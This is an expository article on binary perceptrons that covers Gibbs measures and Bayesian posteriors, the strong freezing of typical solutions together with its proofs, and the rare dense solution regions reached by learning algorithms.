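# Typical Equilibrium Solutions and the Rare Dense Regions That Learning Algorithms Find

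## Perceptrons, Gibbs measures and Bayesian posteriors

An algorithm trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each input counts, until the network's outputs fit a set of training examples. Usually very many weight settings fit equally well. One way to describe the outcome of learning is to give each of these settings a probability and work out what a random draw would look like. Statistical physicists do this with a Gibbs measure and Bayesian statisticians with a posterior distribution, and in the simplest networks the two can be identical. But a learning algorithm changes the weights step by step, and it may stop at a kind of setting that a random draw would almost never produce.

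The binary perceptron is the standard example of this mismatch. A perceptron models a single neuron, and in the binary version each of its N weights is either +1 or −1, giving 2^N possible settings. Almost all the settings that fit the data are isolated from one another, but efficient algorithms find settings that have many others that fit the data nearby.

### Two kinds of constraint

An input to the perceptron is a pattern, a list of N numbers. The neuron multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum, w·x for weights w and pattern x, is the projection of the weights on the pattern, and its sign is the neuron's output. The theory assumes random patterns with independent entries of mean zero and variance one. For any fixed w, the projection is then a sum of N random terms, and its typical size is √N, or about 100 when N is 10,000, so the thresholds below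 are in units of √N.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, treat both standard versions of the model side by side. In the asymmetric perceptron every pattern x carries a label y, which is +1 or −1, and the weights must satisfy

y (w·x) ≥ κ√N.

If κ is zero, the output only has to have the same sign as the label. A positive κ also requires some room to spare, called the margin, so that a slightly corrupted pattern still gets the right label. Geometrically, the weight settings are the corners of an N-dimensional cube. Each pattern defines a plane that cuts the cube, and only the corners on one side are allowed.

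Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, introduced the symmetric version, which drops the labels and asks for

|w·x| ≤ κ√N.

In the symmetric model, a slab replaces the plane, and the corners inside the slab satisfy the constraint. For example, an experimenter might divide N people into two groups, +1 and −1, so that the groups are nearly balanced on each of M traits. A larger κ makes the asymmetric problem harder and the symmetric one easier. The symmetric model is mathematically attractive because if w satisfies all its constraints then so does −w, which makes the solutions far easier to count.

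In both models, a solution is a weight setting that satisfies every constraint. With M patterns and N weights, the constraint density is α = M/N. In the theory, M and N grow together while α stays fixed. The Hamming distance between two settings is the number of weights at which they differ. Two solutions are "far apart" in this literature if their Hamming distance is a fixed fraction of N, however small.

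In the symmetric model, a short calculation bounds the number of constraints that can be satisfied together. At κ = 1, a fixed w satisfies a single constraint with probability p ≈ 0.683, the chance that a standard normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean. The patterns are independent, so w satisfies all M constraints with probability p^M, and the expected number of solutions is 2^N × p^(αN). Above α ≈ 1.816 this expectation shrinks to zero as N grows, and so does the probability that any solution exists. Aubin and colleagues proved, assuming one numerical hypothesis, that this bound equals the storage capacity, the largest density at which solutions exist with high probability.

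The same calculation gives the wrong capacity for the asymmetric model. At κ = 0 each constraint removes half of the settings on average, which suggests a capacity of 1, but the true value is about 0.833. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted this value in 1989 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, and by Gong and Li's account mathematicians needed more than three decades to prove it. The calculation fails because a few rare data sets with enormous numbers of solutions inflate the average, while nearly all others have exponentially fewer.

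### Random labels and a teacher

In the storage problem, labels are assigned by coin flip, independently of the patterns, so a perceptron can only memorize them. The natural question is how many labeled patterns it can store. With a thousand weights and zero margin, it can store about 833. Because no rule generates the labels, a new pattern has no correct label.

In the teacher–student problem, a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. Its weights are random, and the student is given only the patterns and the teacher's outputs. Here a solution always exists, because the teacher is one. The main quantity of interest is the generalization error, the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new pattern. For Gaussian patterns and zero margin, this error depends only on the fraction of weights on which they agree. A student that differs from the teacher in a tenth of its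 weights misclassifies about a fifth of new patterns.

The number of solutions falls as the amount of data grows. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) gives α ≈ 1.25 as the density above which the teacher is the only solution. This threshold cannot be below 1, because each label carries at most one bit and the teacher has N bits.

### From energy to posterior

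Physicists describe a system in equilibrium by giving each of its states a probability that falls exponentially with the state's energy. To apply this to learning, let the states be the weight settings and let the energy E(w) be the number of patterns whose constraint w violates. The Gibbs measure is then

P(w) = exp(−β E(w)) / Z,

where β is the inverse of the temperature and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−β E(w)) over all 2^N settings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Minus the logarithm of Z is the free energy.

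Each violated pattern multiplies a setting's weight in the sum by exp(−β). At high temperature β is near zero and violations hardly matter. As the temperature falls to zero, β grows without limit, and any setting with even one violation loses all its probability to the settings with none. These all have energy zero and hence the same probability. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, use this limit to turn a question about the existence of solutions into one about equilibrium: the measure becomes uniform over the solutions, and for binary weights Z becomes their number. (Above capacity, where there are no solutions, the measure settles on the settings with the fewest violations.)

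The zero-temperature Gibbs measure is also the Bayesian posterior when the prior is uniform and the labels are noiseless. The prior is the distribution over weights before any data, here 2^(−N) for each setting. The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels if w were the true weights. With noiseless labels, it is one if w reproduces all of them and zero otherwise. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it is zero for every setting that misses a label and equal for all the rest.

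The Gibbs measure at positive temperature can also be read as a Bayesian posterior. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and κ = 0. A setting w that disagrees with E of the M labels then has likelihood ε^E × (1 − ε)^(M−E). Up to a factor that doesn't depend on w, this equals exp(−βE) with β = ln((1 − ε)/ε). Label noise of 1% corresponds to β ≈ 4.6, and the noise goes to zero as β goes to infinity. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives the general form, which allows any prior in place of the uniform one and any training loss in place of the error count.

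In the teacher–student problem, the teacher's weights are drawn uniformly at random, so the posterior after M labels is exactly what an observer could know about them. The teacher therefore looks like any other draw from the posterior. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) makes the same point in physics terms, describing the teacher as indistinguishable from the other typical solutions apart from its perfect generalization. In the storage problem, the labels were not generated from weights, so the posterior is just a name for the uniform measure over solutions.

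The identification depends on the likelihood. A logistic likelihood, the usual choice in classification, rises smoothly as a pattern moves away from the boundary, so its posterior favours some solutions over others. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, therefore analyse the two measures separately for linear classifiers with continuous weights. An interpolator is a setting of the weights that fits all the training data, and when weights are continuous, solutions are measured by volume instead of counted. Claims about "the posterior" apply to the uniform measure only if the prior and likelihood are flat as described above.

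### Why the most numerous solutions take all the probability

The number of solutions grows or shrinks exponentially with N, so we write it as 2^(sN), where s is the entropy per weight. (Physicists often use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) For the symmetric perceptron with κ = 1, the calculation above gives s ≈ 1 − 0.55α, which is one bit per weight before any constraint and zero at capacity. In the asymmetric model, the average number of solutions is misleading. Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains that one instead averages the logarithm of the number over data sets, because the logarithm behaves like a sum of many independent terms and is nearly the same for almost every data set.

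We can group the solutions by a property, such as their distance from a given point or their error on new data. Each group has its own entropy per weight. If one group has entropy s₁ and another has a smaller entropy s₂, the second group is smaller by a factor of 2^((s₁ − s₂)N). A gap of 0.01 makes it about a thousand times smaller at N = 1,000 and 2^1000 times smaller at N = 100,000. As N grows, the probability of drawing from the group with the highest entropy approaches 1. Solutions in this group are called typical, which means only that all but a vanishing fraction of draws share the property in question.

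For example, in the asymmetric model at zero margin, two random solutions differ in half of their weights when there are almost no patterns. Malatesta finds that this fraction falls steadily as patterns are added and is still about 0.22 at capacity. Pairs at other distances exist, but drawing two solutions at random will not produce them.

A cluster's share of the solutions does not determine how likely a search is to find it. In an invented example, a perceptron has 2^(0.3N) solutions scattered all over the cube and another 2^(0.2N) in one cluster. At N = 1,000 the cluster holds 2^200 solutions, more than 10^60, but its share of the total is only 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). A machine that had drawn a billion random solutions every second since the Big Bang would most likely have missed the cluster. Yet a search that changes a few weights at a time might reach it on every run, if the cluster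 has a broad approach and the scattered solutions have none.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies a procedure for which the two do coincide. The procedure, "guess and check", repeatedly draws weights from the prior until a draw fits the whole training set. That draw is an exact sample from the posterior over solutions. In the example, however, guess and check would take about 2^700 guesses, so any practical algorithm must work differently.

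### What training does instead

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training networks, repeatedly uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how the loss changes with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The probability that SGD ends at a given solution need not equal that solution's posterior probability. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the noise from the batches differs between directions and changes with the weights and the data, so SGD need not have a Gibbs measure as its equilibrium.

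*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) needs uniform samples for its experiments on random interpolators, so it uses guess and check instead of SGD, which may favour particular parts of the solution set. Solutions found by gradient descent can also generalize better than typical ones. Chen and El Alaoui proved that, when examples are few relative to weights, all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating linear classifiers generalize almost equally well. They also computed the performance of gradient descent on the same problem and found that, over a large range of settings, it generalizes better than this typical level, so the classifiers it returns belong to the exponentially small fraction.

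Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, call the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling a long-standing open question in the theory of deep learning. Here, the question is when the weights that an algorithm returns share the properties of a typical posterior draw, and what describes those weights when they do not. The answer matters a great deal for singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. In the example above, however, the search ended outside the region that held most of the volume.

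## Why almost every solution of a binary perceptron is isolated

Flipping a few weights of a random solution of a large binary perceptron almost never produces another solution. More precisely, there is a positive number δ, depending on the constraint density and κ, such that a typical solution has no other solution within Hamming distance δN. This property, called strong freezing, holds at every positive constraint density, even far below capacity.

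Almost every solution is isolated because every pattern involves every weight. In any solution, a few patterns lie very close to the boundary of their constraint, and flipping even one weight moves all of them slightly. In a large network, at least some will almost certainly cross the boundary.

### The prediction from physics

The first evidence for isolation came from the replica method, which physicists use to average log Z over data sets, where Z is the number of solutions. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging Z^n for a whole number n is easier, because Z^n counts the ways of choosing n solutions, with repeats allowed. These solutions share the same data, so averaging over the data couples them, and the result depends only on the overlap of each pair, which measures how much the two solutions agree. Physicists then guess the form of the overlaps, and the simplest guess, replica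 symmetry, gives every pair the same overlap. Finally, they let n shrink to zero, where (Z^n − 1)/n approaches log Z. A formula derived for whole n is not guaranteed in general to hold in this limit, so the results are predictions rather than theorems.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, found that a single overlap was not enough for the asymmetric model. Their improved solution has two overlaps, one between copies in the same cluster of settings and one between copies in different clusters. The overlap within a cluster is exactly 1, so a cluster has essentially no width. They described a "total freezing" below a critical temperature, where the entropy per weight is zero and the energy stops changing, and compared it to the random energy model, a toy system that gives each state an independent random energy.

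However, Krauth and Mézard found this frozen solution only above capacity. Below capacity, their equations gave only the single-overlap solution. Later authors usually credit them with predicting frozen solutions below capacity too, but that prediction comes from a later reading of the theory. The total number of solutions could not have shown whether they are isolated. Aubin and colleagues explain that the theory assigns the same free energy to one broad cloud of solutions and to a collection of separate points with the same typical distance between them. Telling these apart requires looking at the surroundings of a solution.

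*Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) counts pairs of solutions at each distance. At distance zero, each solution pairs only with itself, so the count equals the number of solutions. As the distance increases from zero, the entropy of pairs falls with infinite slope for every α > 0, so there are exponentially fewer pairs of very close solutions than there are solutions. Counting pairs is biased towards solutions with many neighbours, because a solution enters the count once for each neighbour. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (Huang and Kabashima, 2014) removes this bias by drawing one solution uniformly at random and counting the others around it.

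The number of solutions that differ from the chosen one in a fraction d of the weights can be written as exp(N V(d)). For small d, the choice of which weights to flip adds about d ln(1/d) to V, and the constraints subtract a multiple of α√d. The square-root term is larger when d is small enough, so V starts at zero, goes negative, and returns to zero only at some minimal distance, which grows with α. Where V is negative, there are typically no solutions.

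Huang and colleagues estimated the minimal distance at about 0.001 or less for α below 0.5, which is about half a weight in the 501-weight networks they simulated. They warned that solutions in a finite network might not be strictly isolated, and the example below shows how large a network has to be for them to be isolated.

### Counting the neighbours of a planted solution

For the symmetric model, one can do the same count without replicas, by changing the order in which things are drawn. Instead of drawing random patterns and then looking for a solution, draw the weights w first and then draw random patterns that w satisfies. Mathematicians call this the planted model. Take a second setting that differs from w in k weights. If p is the probability that a random pattern admits w and q(k) the probability that it admits both settings, then each planted pattern admits the second setting with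 probability q(k)/p. The expected number of solutions at distance k from w is therefore

(N choose k) × (q(k)/p)^M.

Aubin and colleagues derived this formula and found the same infinite slope at distance zero. They conjectured that typical solutions lie in clusters whose entropy per weight vanishes, but expected each cluster to hold many solutions.

The planted model also shows how close a solution comes to breaking its constraints. Each scaled projection w·x/√N has a standard normal distribution truncated to the interval from −κ to κ. The margin, κ − |w·x|/√N, is the distance to the nearer end of that interval. The density is positive at both ends (at κ = 1 it is 0.35 there, compared with 0.58 in the middle), so some patterns always have very small margins.

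Let κ = 1 and α = 0.5, with Gaussian patterns, and take N = 10,000. There are 5,000 patterns, and each projection w·x must stay between −100 and 100. About 71 of them are within 2 of the boundary. Flipping weight i changes the projection on each pattern by 2|x_i|, which averages about 1.6, up or down with equal probability. The average movement past a given edge is thus 0.80 per pattern, counting movements the other way as zero. Multiplying this by the density of projections at the edge, by two edges and by the αN patterns gives the expected number of constraints that a single flip violates:

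2 × (0.354/√N) × 0.80 × αN ≈ 0.57 α√N.

In the example, flipping one weight violates about 28.3 constraints on average. The number of violations is close to a Poisson variable, so the chance of no violations is about exp(−28.3), or 5 × 10^(−13). With 10,000 weights to flip, the expected number of one-flip neighbours that are also solutions is about 5 × 10^(−9).

At N = 100, however, a flip violates only 2.8 constraints on average. The chance that it violates none is about exp(−2.8), or 6%, so a solution has around 6 one-flip neighbours that are also solutions. The exact formula used in the table gives a slightly lower number.

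| Weights N | Patterns M | Constraints violated by one flip | Expected one-flip neighbours | Expected two-flip neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 8.9 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 28 | 4.8 × 10^(−9) | 1.8 × 10^(−10) |

The solutions of a small perceptron form clusters, which could wrongly suggest that strong freezing fails at low density. Exhaustive search over all 2^N settings is feasible only up to a few dozen weights, and at that size a solution at α = 0.5 has many neighbours. The expected number of one-flip neighbours falls below one only at about 450 weights for α = 0.5, and at about 34,000 for α = 0.1.

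The empty zone around a solution is also fairly narrow in this example. At N = 10,000, the expected number of solutions at distance k stays below one up to k = 15 and exceeds one at k = 16. As N grows, the width of the zone approaches about 0.14% of the weights, which is small but still a fixed fraction of N, as strong freezing requires.

For the asymmetric model at zero margin, the planted model is the teacher–student problem, with w as the teacher. A student that differs from the teacher in one weight misclassifies a fraction of about 0.64/√N of all patterns. With N = 10,000 and 5,000 patterns, that is about 32 errors on average, so the chance of making none is about exp(−32). A similar estimate covers all small distances, so the teacher is isolated. Since the teacher has the same distribution as a draw from the posterior, almost every posterior draw is isolated too. The planted calculation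 is therefore enough for the teacher–student problem, but the storage problem is harder.

### Proofs for the symmetric model

In the storage problem, the patterns come first, and the solution is a random choice among their solutions. Planting a solution first and then generating patterns to fit it produces different data, because a data set with twice as many solutions is twice as likely to arise. A result about planted solutions therefore carries over to the storage problem only if most data sets have nearly the same number of solutions.

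In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) estimated the number of solutions, Z, by adding patterns one at a time. In the symmetric model, two random solutions nearly always disagree on about half of their weights, so whether one satisfies a new pattern is almost independent of whether the other does. Each new pattern therefore keeps a fraction p of the remaining solutions, with a relative error of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. The errors are not biased up or down, so they largely cancel. After all αN patterns, log Z differs from the logarithm of the average of Z by at most a constant multiple of log N, with high probability.

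Z can therefore fall short of its average by at most a factor of a power of N, so moving from the planted to the random model can multiply small probabilities by at most such a power. Perkins and Xu showed that a planted solution fails to be isolated with probability at most exp(−c√N) for some constant c > 0. This shrinks faster than any power of N grows, so typical solutions of the random model are isolated as well. Their theorem covers distances up to any fixed fraction of the weights below the point where the planted count returns to one solution, which is 0.14% in the example. The proof assumed that a certain explicit function of the distance has only one turning point in the relevant range. Perkins and Xu had plotted the function for many values of α and κ and found no exception, but they had not proved the assumption.

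In the same month, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, removed the assumption and proved a much more precise result. They showed that Z divided by its average converges to a lognormal distribution with explicit parameters. For patterns with entries of ±1, at κ = 1 and α = 0.5, their formula gives log Z a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 10,000 weights there are about 10^2181 solutions, and that number typically varies by only about 14% from one data set to the next.

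This limit implies that the planted and random models are contiguous, meaning that any event whose probability vanishes in one also has vanishing probability in the other. Abbe and colleagues used contiguity to prove that, at every density below capacity, a random solution has no other solution within some distance δN. So the clusters that Aubin and colleagues had expected to contain many solutions typically contain only one. Contiguity also justifies using the truncated Gaussian for the margins of a typical solution in the random model.

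### The proof for the asymmetric model

Neither proof works for the asymmetric model, the one for which physicists originally made the prediction. In that model, Z is expected to be exponentially smaller than its average for nearly all data sets, so planting produces highly unusual data. Gong and Li point out that one can detect the difference by multiplying each pattern by its label and adding up the results. For random labels, the squared length of the total is about MN. For planted data at zero margin, every labeled pattern has a small positive overlap with w, which raises the squared length to about MN(1 + 0.64α). At α = 0.5 that is an increase of about a third.

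In October 2026, Gong and Li proved strong freezing for a general class of models that includes the symmetric perceptron and the asymmetric one at every margin. Beyond the standard assumptions about random patterns, their theorem requires only that the set of allowed projections has an edge with allowed values on one side and forbidden values on the other. It holds at every α > 0 where solutions exist, even when the capacity is unknown.

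The geometric part of the argument generalizes the one-flip calculation. Consider two settings that differ in k weights. Their projections on a pattern share the contribution of the N − k weights on which they agree, which varies on a scale of √N. The other k weights enter with opposite signs, and their contribution has size about √k. A pattern can admit one setting and exclude the other only if the shared part lands within about √k of the boundary. The chance of this is of order √(k/N). (For k = 1, this is the earlier observation that about √N of the constraints are nearly tight.) With αN patterns, the expected number that separate the two settings is a multiple of α√(kN), and the chance that none does is about

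exp(−c√(kN)),

where c is proportional to α.

Now compare this with the number of candidates. There are at most (eN/k)^k settings at distance k from a given one, which is exp(k ln(eN/k)). The survival probability wins if

√(k/N) × ln(eN/k) < c.

The left side depends only on the ratio k/N and goes to zero with it. So for some δ > 0, the inequality holds by a margin at every distance up to δN. Because c is proportional to α, a lower density gives a smaller δ, but δ stays positive. Up to logarithmic factors, the δ from this argument shrinks like α².

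The remaining step is to handle Z, the total number of solutions. The fraction of solutions with a close neighbour is at most the number of close pairs divided by Z, and both numbers depend on the same patterns. If close pairs tended to occur when Z was small, the ratio could be large even though close pairs were rare. Perkins and Xu, and Abbe and colleagues, dealt with this by showing that Z hardly varies. Gong and Li found a method that doesn't require knowing how much Z varies.

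They replace the fixed number of patterns M with a Poisson random number with mean M. Each pattern corresponds to a subset of the cube, the settings it admits. With a Poisson total, the numbers of patterns that produce each possible subset are independent of one another. (Likewise, if the number of customers in a shop is Poisson, the number who pay cash is independent of the number who pay by card.) A setting w is a solution exactly when no pattern excludes it. By independence, knowing this gives no information about the patterns that admit w.

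Adding one more of those patterns can only remove solutions. It can therefore only lower the chance that a nearby setting w′ survives, and it can only raise 1/Z. The FKG inequality, a standard tool in probability theory, applies to exactly this situation: two quantities that respond in opposite directions to the same independent variables cannot be positively correlated. Given that w is a solution, this yields

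average of [1/Z if w′ is also a solution, else 0] ≤ (chance that w′ is a solution) × (average of 1/Z).

The survival estimate bounds the first factor on the right. Multiplying the second factor by the probability that w is a solution and summing over all w gives the average of Z/Z, where Z/Z is 1 if there are solutions and is taken as 0 if there are none. Z therefore cancels, however much it fluctuates. A pattern may be more likely to admit w and exclude w′ than the reverse, so Gong and Li combine the bound with the corresponding one in which w and w′ are exchanged. To return to exactly M patterns, they use the fact that a Poisson variable with mean M equals M with probability at least 1/(3√M). This step multiplies the bound by 3√M, about 210 in the example, which does little to offset the factor exp(−c√N).

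Gong and Li report that the language model GPT-6 proposed the Poisson step. GPT-6 had earlier suggested a different monotonicity argument for their first version, which covered only Gaussian patterns in the asymmetric model. They checked the mathematics and wrote the final proof themselves.

### How rare the exceptions are

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N), all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions are isolated up to distance δN. In most results of this type, the exceptional fraction is exponentially small in N. The bound here is weaker because of pairs of solutions that differ in a single weight. Flipping one weight of a solution gives another solution only if the flip violates none of about √N nearly tight constraints. It violates each with a fixed probability, so it succeeds with probability exp(−c√N). Gong and Li take this as a sign that the rate is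 of the right order, although they prove only the upper bound.

In the example with 10,000 weights, at most about five solutions in a billion have a one-flip neighbour. But there are 10^2181 solutions in total, so more than 10^2000 of them have such a neighbour. Strong freezing concerns the proportion of solutions that are isolated, and the number that are not can still be enormous.

Another solution at a larger distance requires a much bigger accident. If k is a fixed fraction of N, then √(kN) is proportional to N, and so is the exponent. So for any fixed θ between 0 and δ, the fraction of solutions with another solution at a distance between θN and δN is exponentially small in N.

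This limits how common crowded neighbourhoods can be. Suppose a solution has exponentially many others within distance δN. They cannot all be extremely close to it, because for small enough θ there are too few weight settings within θN. Some must lie between θN and δN, so the solution belongs to the exponentially rare group. Such solutions are far rarer than those with one stray neighbour, and a random draw from the uniform measure will in practice never produce one.

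### Why sparse problems behave differently

Isolation at every density is peculiar to problems in which each constraint involves all the variables. In random k-SAT, by contrast, each constraint involves only k randomly chosen true-or-false variables and rules out one combination of their values. With k = 3 and four constraints per variable, a variable appears in 12 constraints on average, and the chance that it appears in none is about exp(−12), or six in a million. A problem with ten million variables therefore has about 60 that can be flipped freely, so every solution belongs to a group of at least 2^60 solutions that differ only in these variables. The number of free variables grows in proportion to N, so typical solutions are not isolated.

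The counting argument fails in 3-SAT for the same reason. Changing a small number j of the variables affects a number of constraints proportional to j, so the chance of breaking none of them is about exp(−cj), compared with exp(−c√(jN)) in the perceptron. There are about (eN/j)^j ways to choose the variables, which exceeds exp(cj) when j/N is small. Aubin and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the expected count for a related symmetric problem with seven variables per constraint and a density of 40. It is positive near distance zero, where the perceptron's is negative.

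Sparse problems freeze only partially, and only once there are enough constraints. According to Gong and Li's summary of the literature, the solutions are well connected at low density. At higher densities they break up into clusters a distance of order N apart, and in typical clusters a fixed fraction of the variables takes the same value in every solution. The closest sparse relatives of the perceptron are "locked" problems, in which every variable appears in at least two constraints and changing a single variable always violates a satisfied constraint. Physicists predict that locked problems also have clusters of a single solution, but only above some positive density. Below it, they expect the distances between solutions to grow only like log N.

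In locked problems, clusters grow to contain exponentially many settings as soon as the temperature is positive and the Gibbs measure allows some violated constraints. Aubin and colleagues extended their pair count for the symmetric perceptron to positive temperature and concluded, by a heuristic argument, that its clusters, by contrast, keep a vanishing entropy per weight at every finite temperature. If they are right, allowing some errors does not make typical draws from the Gibbs measure any less isolated.

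Researchers studying sparse problems often took freezing as a sign that efficient algorithms would fail, and in locked problems the best known algorithms do fail throughout the clustered phase. Huang and Kabashima drew the same conclusion for the perceptron because its typical solutions are isolated, even though efficient algorithms were already finding solutions at positive densities.

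## Dense regions of solutions, and how well their members generalize

Because simple algorithms can solve large perceptrons, some physicists began looking for solutions that are exceptions to freezing. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) replaced the uniform measure over solutions with one that favours solutions surrounded by many others. They calculated that some regions are so dense with solutions that, near the centre, almost every weight setting is a solution.

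### Counting the solutions around a point

Pick any weight setting w̃, called the reference, and let n(w̃, d) be the number of solutions that differ from it in exactly dN weights. The local entropy of the reference at distance d is

S(w̃, d) = (1/N) ln n(w̃, d).

The reference may or may not be a solution itself. There can't be more solutions at distance d than there are settings, so, as Malatesta points out, the local entropy of any reference is at most

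S_max(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d).

A perceptron with no constraints reaches this maximum everywhere. At d = 0.01 the maximum is about 0.056, which for 10,000 weights corresponds to roughly 10^242 settings that differ from the reference in 100 weights. A reference lies in a dense region if its local entropy is positive at all small distances. In the densest regions, the local entropy is also close to the maximum.

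Huang and Kabashima's calculation of the surroundings of a typical solution averages the local entropy over reference solutions drawn uniformly from all solutions. Such an average can't reveal a dense region. Local entropy never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so if the solutions in dense regions are a fraction exp(−cN) of the total, they raise the average by at most 0.69 × exp(−cN), which is negligible for large N.

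### Weighting a point by its surroundings

The 2015 measure gives each reference solution a probability proportional to

exp(y N S(w̃, d)) = n(w̃, d)^y.

The number y acts as an inverse temperature, and the energy is minus the local entropy. The factor N in the exponent is essential because dense regions are exponentially rare in N. If exp(NΣ) reference solutions have local entropy s, their total weight is exp(N(Σ + ys)), so for large enough y, a high s can compensate for a low Σ.

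In the invented example from earlier, 2^(0.3N) solutions are scattered and 2^(0.2N) are in one cluster. Suppose also that, at some distance d, each scattered solution has 2^(0.05N) others and each cluster member has 2^(0.15N). The total weight is then 2^((0.3 + 0.05y)N) for the scattered solutions and 2^((0.2 + 0.15y)N) for the cluster. These are equal at y = 1. At y = 2 the cluster's total is larger by a factor of 2^(0.1N), so when N = 1,000 practically every draw comes from the cluster.

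At y = 0 the measure is uniform over solutions. At y = 1 each reference counts once for every solution at distance d, which is essentially the pair count of Huang and colleagues. For larger whole y, n^y is the number of ways to choose y solutions at that distance, with repeats allowed, so the measure can also describe y copies of the perceptron tied to a common reference. As y grows without limit, only the references with the most solutions at distance d remain. These references can change with d, because the setting with the most solutions 1% away may not have the most 10% away.

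Baldassi and colleagues computed the properties of this measure with the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. For random labels, this gives nine simultaneous equations. They increased y until Σ, the entropy of the references themselves, fell to zero, because a negative Σ would imply fewer than one reference, which is impossible. The local entropy reaches its true maximum at infinite y, where replica symmetry fails, so they regard their values as probable lower bounds.

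### How dense the regions are

For random labels at zero margin, the calculation gives positive local entropy near d = 0 at every density α below capacity. The curves for different densities almost coincide there and nearly match S_max. As α increases, the dense core shrinks, then vanishes at capacity. Above α ≈ 0.77, the curve stops rising steadily with distance, which the researchers interpret as a break-up of the structure around the core. Far from the reference, the local entropy settles at the entropy of the whole solution set, because typical solutions dominate the count at that distance.

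Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, stress that there are exponentially many dense solutions, although they make up an exponentially small share of the total. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the calculation from weights of ±1 to weights with several discrete levels and again found mostly isolated solutions alongside rare dense regions.

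All these results come from the replica method, whose standard version had not revealed the dense regions. In that version, the Parisi parameter already weights clusters of solutions by their size, much as y weights references by their surroundings. Physicists normally keep this parameter between 0 and 1, because only those values can describe equilibrium. In 2015 Baldassi and colleagues tried larger values in the standard equations for the asymmetric model and still saw no sign of dense regions. They concluded that fixing the distance from a reference was crucial.

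In *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023) found large clusters in the standard equations for the symmetric model, at parameter values far above 1. Part of the curve that describes these clusters lies on a branch that physicists had usually discarded as unphysical, and solving the equations in the usual way, at a fixed parameter value, can't reach some of the curve. This removes one reason to doubt the 2015 result, since a method meant to count all clusters no longer appears to contradict it.

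*Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2025) checks the replica results using random duality theory, which relates the original problem to a simpler one built from independent Gaussian variables. The calculation finds the highest local entropy around any reference configuration, whether or not that configuration is a solution. Its results closely match those of the replica method, including a breakdown between α = 0.77 and 0.78. They were computed numerically at the second level of a hierarchy of increasingly detailed formulas, so the agreement supports the replica results but doesn't prove them.

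### Solutions with a margin

A simpler way to reach the dense regions is to keep the problem at κ = 0 but look at solutions that also satisfy the constraints for some larger value κ̃, called their margin. These solutions are exponentially rarer than those with no margin, but they have other solutions nearby.

*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the largest margin at α = 0.5 is about 0.418. In a solution with this margin and 10,000 weights, every projection is at least 41.8 on the correct side of zero. If the pattern entries are ±1, flipping one weight moves each projection by 2, so 20 flips move it by at most 40. All of the roughly 4 × 10^61 settings within 20 flips are therefore solutions too. A typical solution of the same problem almost certainly has no other solution even one flip away.

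This guarantee covers only about κ̃√N/2 flips, a vanishing fraction of N. At larger distances, some choices of weights to flip would break a constraint, but in most choices the movements largely cancel. The local entropy around the reference is then roughly

S_max(d) + α × (average of ln p),

where p is the probability that a pattern's constraint survives when a random dN weights flip, and the average runs over the patterns. Barbier and colleagues proved a formula of this kind for the symmetric model, with a reference drawn from the solutions at a stricter κ. Their theorem holds in a limit where both α and κ go to zero, and it assumes that the entropy is sufficiently concentrated around its average.

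The same formula gives a rough estimate for the example, although α = 0.5 is well outside the theorem's range. Flipping 100 of the 10,000 weights typically moves a projection by about 20, half the margin. A pattern that starts exactly at the margin then has about a 2% chance of ending up on the wrong side. If all 5,000 patterns started there, the local entropy would be about 0.056 − 0.010 = 0.046, or 82% of the maximum. Around 10^198 of the 10^242 settings at that distance would be solutions, a fraction of only 10^(−43). So almost every setting is a solution only very close to the reference. Farther out, the number of solutions is close to the number of settings only when their exponents are compared.

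The 2021 replica calculation shows how the surroundings change with the margin of the reference. It draws the reference uniformly from the solutions with margin κ̃ and counts the zero-margin solutions around it. At α = 0.5:

| Margin of the reference | Surrounding zero-margin solutions |
|---|---|
| 0 | None nearby |
| Between 0 and about 0.03 | A small dense ball, then a range of distances with no solutions |
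| About 0.03 to 0.04 | Solutions at every distance, but fewer beyond the edge of the ball than at its edge |
| About 0.04 to 0.418 | More and more solutions with distance, with no visible edge |

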